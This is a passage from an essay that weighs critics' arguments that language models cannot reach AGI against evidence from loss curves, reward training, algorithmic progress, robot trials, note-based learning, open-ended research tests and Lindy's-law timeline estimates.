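| 1 million | 1.50 | 1.64 |
| 1 trillion | 0.75 | 1.20 |

Over the first thousandfold increase, the curves never differ by more than 1%. A researcher whose measurements were off by that much could not tell whether the loss would eventually level off at 1 or keep falling towards zero. So neither critics nor supporters can infer how close the floor is from the fact that the curve is flattening or that it follows the formula.

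OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). All were tested on the same body of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, which is seven times as fast. A drop from 0.9 to 0.7 would take nine years at the earlier rate and about 15 months at the later one. Anyone who concluded from the slow years, in 2025, that progress had stalled for good would have been extrapolating a trend that ended in early 2026.

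These figures don't show where the floor is either. They are plotted against dates, and Raschka would still like to see them plotted against computation. Models may also have improved at predicting OpenAI's code because developers put more code into the training data, which may not have helped with anything else. And companies' figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. For example, if two models each have a total loss of 1.8 on a word, the one that splits it into two tokens averages 0.9 per token and the one that splits it into three averages 0.6, though they predict the word equally well.

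### Why loss is not ability

Marcus argued in 2022 that falling loss would not bring understanding, and he named the scaling study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an incomplete measure, but his reason is different. Loss describes a model after the first stage of training, so it misses whatever the model gains from training by reward.

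A model can be better than another at predicting text but worse at solving problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures for models' loss and their scores on an index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but o1 had much more reinforcement learning and scores 142.5 against GPT-4o's 127. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, with a loss of 0.876 against 0.902, but scores 137 against o3's 149.

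This supports Marcus's claim about the measure, but not his conclusion. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, while ability rose a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this was when people were saying the first stage of training had hit a wall.

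Reward training probably caused the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three of four measures, and that models that reason before answering show both a sudden jump and a trend two to three times as steep. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of comments, that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If both speed-ups came from the arrival of large-scale reward training, they were a single change that reached the two companies at different times, and critics could reasonably conclude that there is no reason to expect another.

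### How much progress came from scaling?

Kaplan also reports that better algorithms have contributed the most to the growth of abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also notes, and some of them were among the best in the world. The usual outside estimate for GPT-4, from 2023, is about 2 × 10²⁵. With the b of 0.05 from the 2020 study, five times as much computation would remove less than 8% of the loss above the floor. The size of the training run therefore wasn't the main reason the models of 2026 were so much better than GPT-4.

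This is a change from earlier years. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 estimate, found that algorithms had improved quickly but that increased computation had contributed even more to progress.

The effects of better methods and more computation are hard to separate, however. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses methods that help more in larger training runs. In his made-up example, one method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company that adopts the method and builds the larger system gets a benefit that neither change would have produced alone. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, presumably because researchers need it to test their ideas.

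If Kaplan is right, Marcus was correct that adding data and chips was not enough, but no wall stopped progress. Anyone who projects the past few years' progress forward in a straight line would also be assuming that researchers will keep having good ideas at the same rate, which is less predictable than progress from buying more chips. Researchers' recent record is good, but no formula guarantees that it will continue.

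### Is it still the same approach?

Critics can answer much of this evidence by arguing that developers succeeded only by abandoning the approach the critics had attacked and quietly adopting the critics' own ideas, while still calling their systems language models. This reply has some merit. When o3 solved ARC puzzles, Chollet described it as searching through possible chains of thought for one that worked, which he considered a departure from earlier models. In a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus argued that models had improved partly by writing and running code, which is a symbolic method. Sutton had worked on learning by reward for decades before language models came to depend on it.

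Supporters reply that the approach always included such growth. OpenAI published work on training language models with human preferences in 2019, and had given one a web browser by the end of 2021, a few months before Marcus's article. The core of the approach is also unchanged, since developers still train a transformer to predict text. In Raschka's account, that stage plays a large part because it supplies the knowledge that later training lets the model access and the surrounding software lets it apply.

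Whether progress from reward training and tools counts against these predictions depends largely on when each was made and how it was worded. In 2022 many people thought that scaling would be enough, and Marcus can fairly cite reward training and tools as evidence against that view. But he can't defend everything he has said since in the same way. By February 2025 he knew about models that reason at length, and he predicted that they would "probably" not rescue the approach. LeCun in 2026 and Sutton in 2025 were also speaking about systems that already had reward training and tools, so further success by such systems would count against their claims.

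Critics have also said what they think is missing, some more precisely than others. LeCun says it is a model of the world learned from sensory data, and Sutton says it is learning that continues during use. If language models reach AGI only after someone adds one of these, the critic who proposed it will have been right that it was needed, and supporters will have been right that language models could incorporate it. A call for "genuinely new ideas" is too vague to test, since almost any successful change could be counted as one afterwards.

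### Language models and the physical world

LeCun often supports his case with a calculation. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

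The comparison counts bytes, which are a bad measure of how much there is to learn. A child sees nearly the same thing from one moment to the next, whereas people wrote the text to tell each other things. People born blind also grow up with general intelligence, without any of those 10¹⁴ bytes. The calculation does show that there is plenty to learn from sources other than text. Nobody disputes that, and leading language models now train on images as well.

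Robots provide a more direct test. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot on ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models learn nothing useful about physical objects. But the model still failed 39 times, in a simulation that was presumably easier to handle than a real environment.

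Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a trial of a real humanoid robot on Mercedes-Benz production lines. The robot, which ran Google DeepMind's models, picked and packed car parts with a 96% success rate. That is impressive for a factory, though at that rate it would get 40 parts in every thousand wrong. LeCun could also argue that packing parts is a narrow job, and that models built specially for robots have had the kind of physical training he recommends.

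The robot results count against the stronger form of LeCun's claim, that descendants of language models cannot deal with the physical world. He may still be right that world models will learn to deal with it better, or from less data. Testing this would require giving both kinds of system the same robot, tasks and amount of practice. AAAI's chapter on robots is more hopeful than AAAI's remark about common sense suggests, since it says there is no intrinsic obstacle so far to building robots that perform as well as people.

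### Learning on the job

Sutton's complaint that language models stop learning is true of their weights. Developers usually freeze the weights before release, and conversations with users don't change them.

But a system can learn without changing its weights, by keeping notes and rereading them. Models did roughly this in the ARC-AGI-3 games, which they learned to play from scratch once they were allowed to remember their own reasoning. The working definition of AGI requires a system to learn, but not to store what it learns in its weights, so this objection would fail if notes were enough.

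Whether they are enough probably depends on how long the learning takes. A person reading 250 words a minute gets through 750,000 words, or roughly a million tokens, in 50 hours, so a model that could hold a million tokens at once would have room for little more than a week of full-time reading. An apprentice electrician learns for years, and much of that knowledge is hard to put into words. A model that had to learn the trade from notes would need to keep compressing them, and might lose the details that matter. The games don't test this, because a person can learn one in a short sitting. Sutton's objection therefore remains unresolved. A fair test would follow a system for months in a job it had not been trained for.

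### Open-ended work

In February 2025 Marcus pointed out that companies were demonstrating their reasoning models on mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers and developers can generate as many verified practice problems as they like. He doubted that the same methods would work well in the "open-ended real world". This is the most useful of his forecasts because he specified where the models should succeed as well as where they should fail.

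The first half has come true, and AI's proofs of famous conjectures go further than he can have expected. The second half has some support. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. Their project, CRUX, tests AI agents on long, messy tasks. In one of its first tests, agents wrote AI research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them.

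This is better evidence than another benchmark score, because nobody could have practised against the reviewers. But it is only a first result, and it predates the newest models. Most people could not write an acceptable research paper either, so a system could fail this test and still be an AGI. Part of the chasm may also come from how success is measured. Success at open-ended work takes longer to show up, because experts can disagree for years about whether a piece of research was any good, while a computer can confirm a correct proof within hours.

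Kapoor and colleagues don't draw Marcus's conclusion either. They expect abilities to keep improving quickly, take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to repeat their tests with better models. If models still write bad papers after several more generations but their proofs keep improving, the case that reward training depends on checkable answers will be much stronger.

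### How far away is AGI if the critics are right?

In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander disputes the common inference that AGI is a long way off if language models cannot reach it. If AGI does need a discovery as important as the transformer, introduced in 2017, he estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already.

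The rule comes from assuming that we are equally likely to be at any point in a thing's lifetime. If it is A years old, the probability that it will end within t more years is then

t / (A + t).

Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so there is a 50% chance that something comparable will arrive within nine years and a 25% chance within three. If AGI needs an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 50% chance of one within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. He points out that a 25% chance within three to five years is no reason to stop worrying. He also thinks the rule overestimates the wait, because the field has far more researchers than it used to and AI will increasingly help them.

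But the formula is consistent with a critic's claim that a new approach may take decades. It gives a one-in-three chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 18 years, and the same chance that the next deep-learning-sized advance takes more than 32. Alexander's list of landmarks has a gap of 43 years, between the multilayer perceptron in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the formula in 1976 would have expected the next landmark around 1985, 25 years too early.

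A larger gap in the argument is that Alexander estimates when the next big idea will arrive, but AGI might need two or three of them. The effect of ruling out language models depends on how many are needed. In the first section's calculation, it lowered the chance of AGI by 2035 from 48% to 15%, the assumed chance of reaching AGI by another route. Suppose instead that one transformer-sized advance would be enough and would take three years to build on. It would have to arrive by 2032, which has a 40% chance by Lindy's law. Ruling out language models would then lower the overall estimate only from 58% to 40%. If there is only a 50% chance that one such advance would be enough, and no time for a second, the estimate would fall from 50% to 20%.

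Alexander also expects any delay to be short, because companies have proposals for new approaches "already lying around" and would try them all as soon as language models stopped improving. They already own the computers, so a new method would not have to wait for hardware as neural networks did. The point about hardware is good, but the one about ideas is less convincing, because the idea that AGI needs may not be among the proposals. Alexander himself says that the leading companies won't risk pursuing new approaches while the current one still works. If so, those proposals will be badly underdeveloped when somebody needs them.

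Even if language models can never become AGI, they can also affect how soon another approach does. A model that could do good AI research might discover that approach. The rejected papers suggest that models could not yet do this alone in 2026, although they already write much of the code that researchers use. The two probabilities in the sum are therefore linked. If language models turn out to be bad at open-ended research, a forecaster should lower both the chance that they will reach AGI and the chance that something else will reach it soon.
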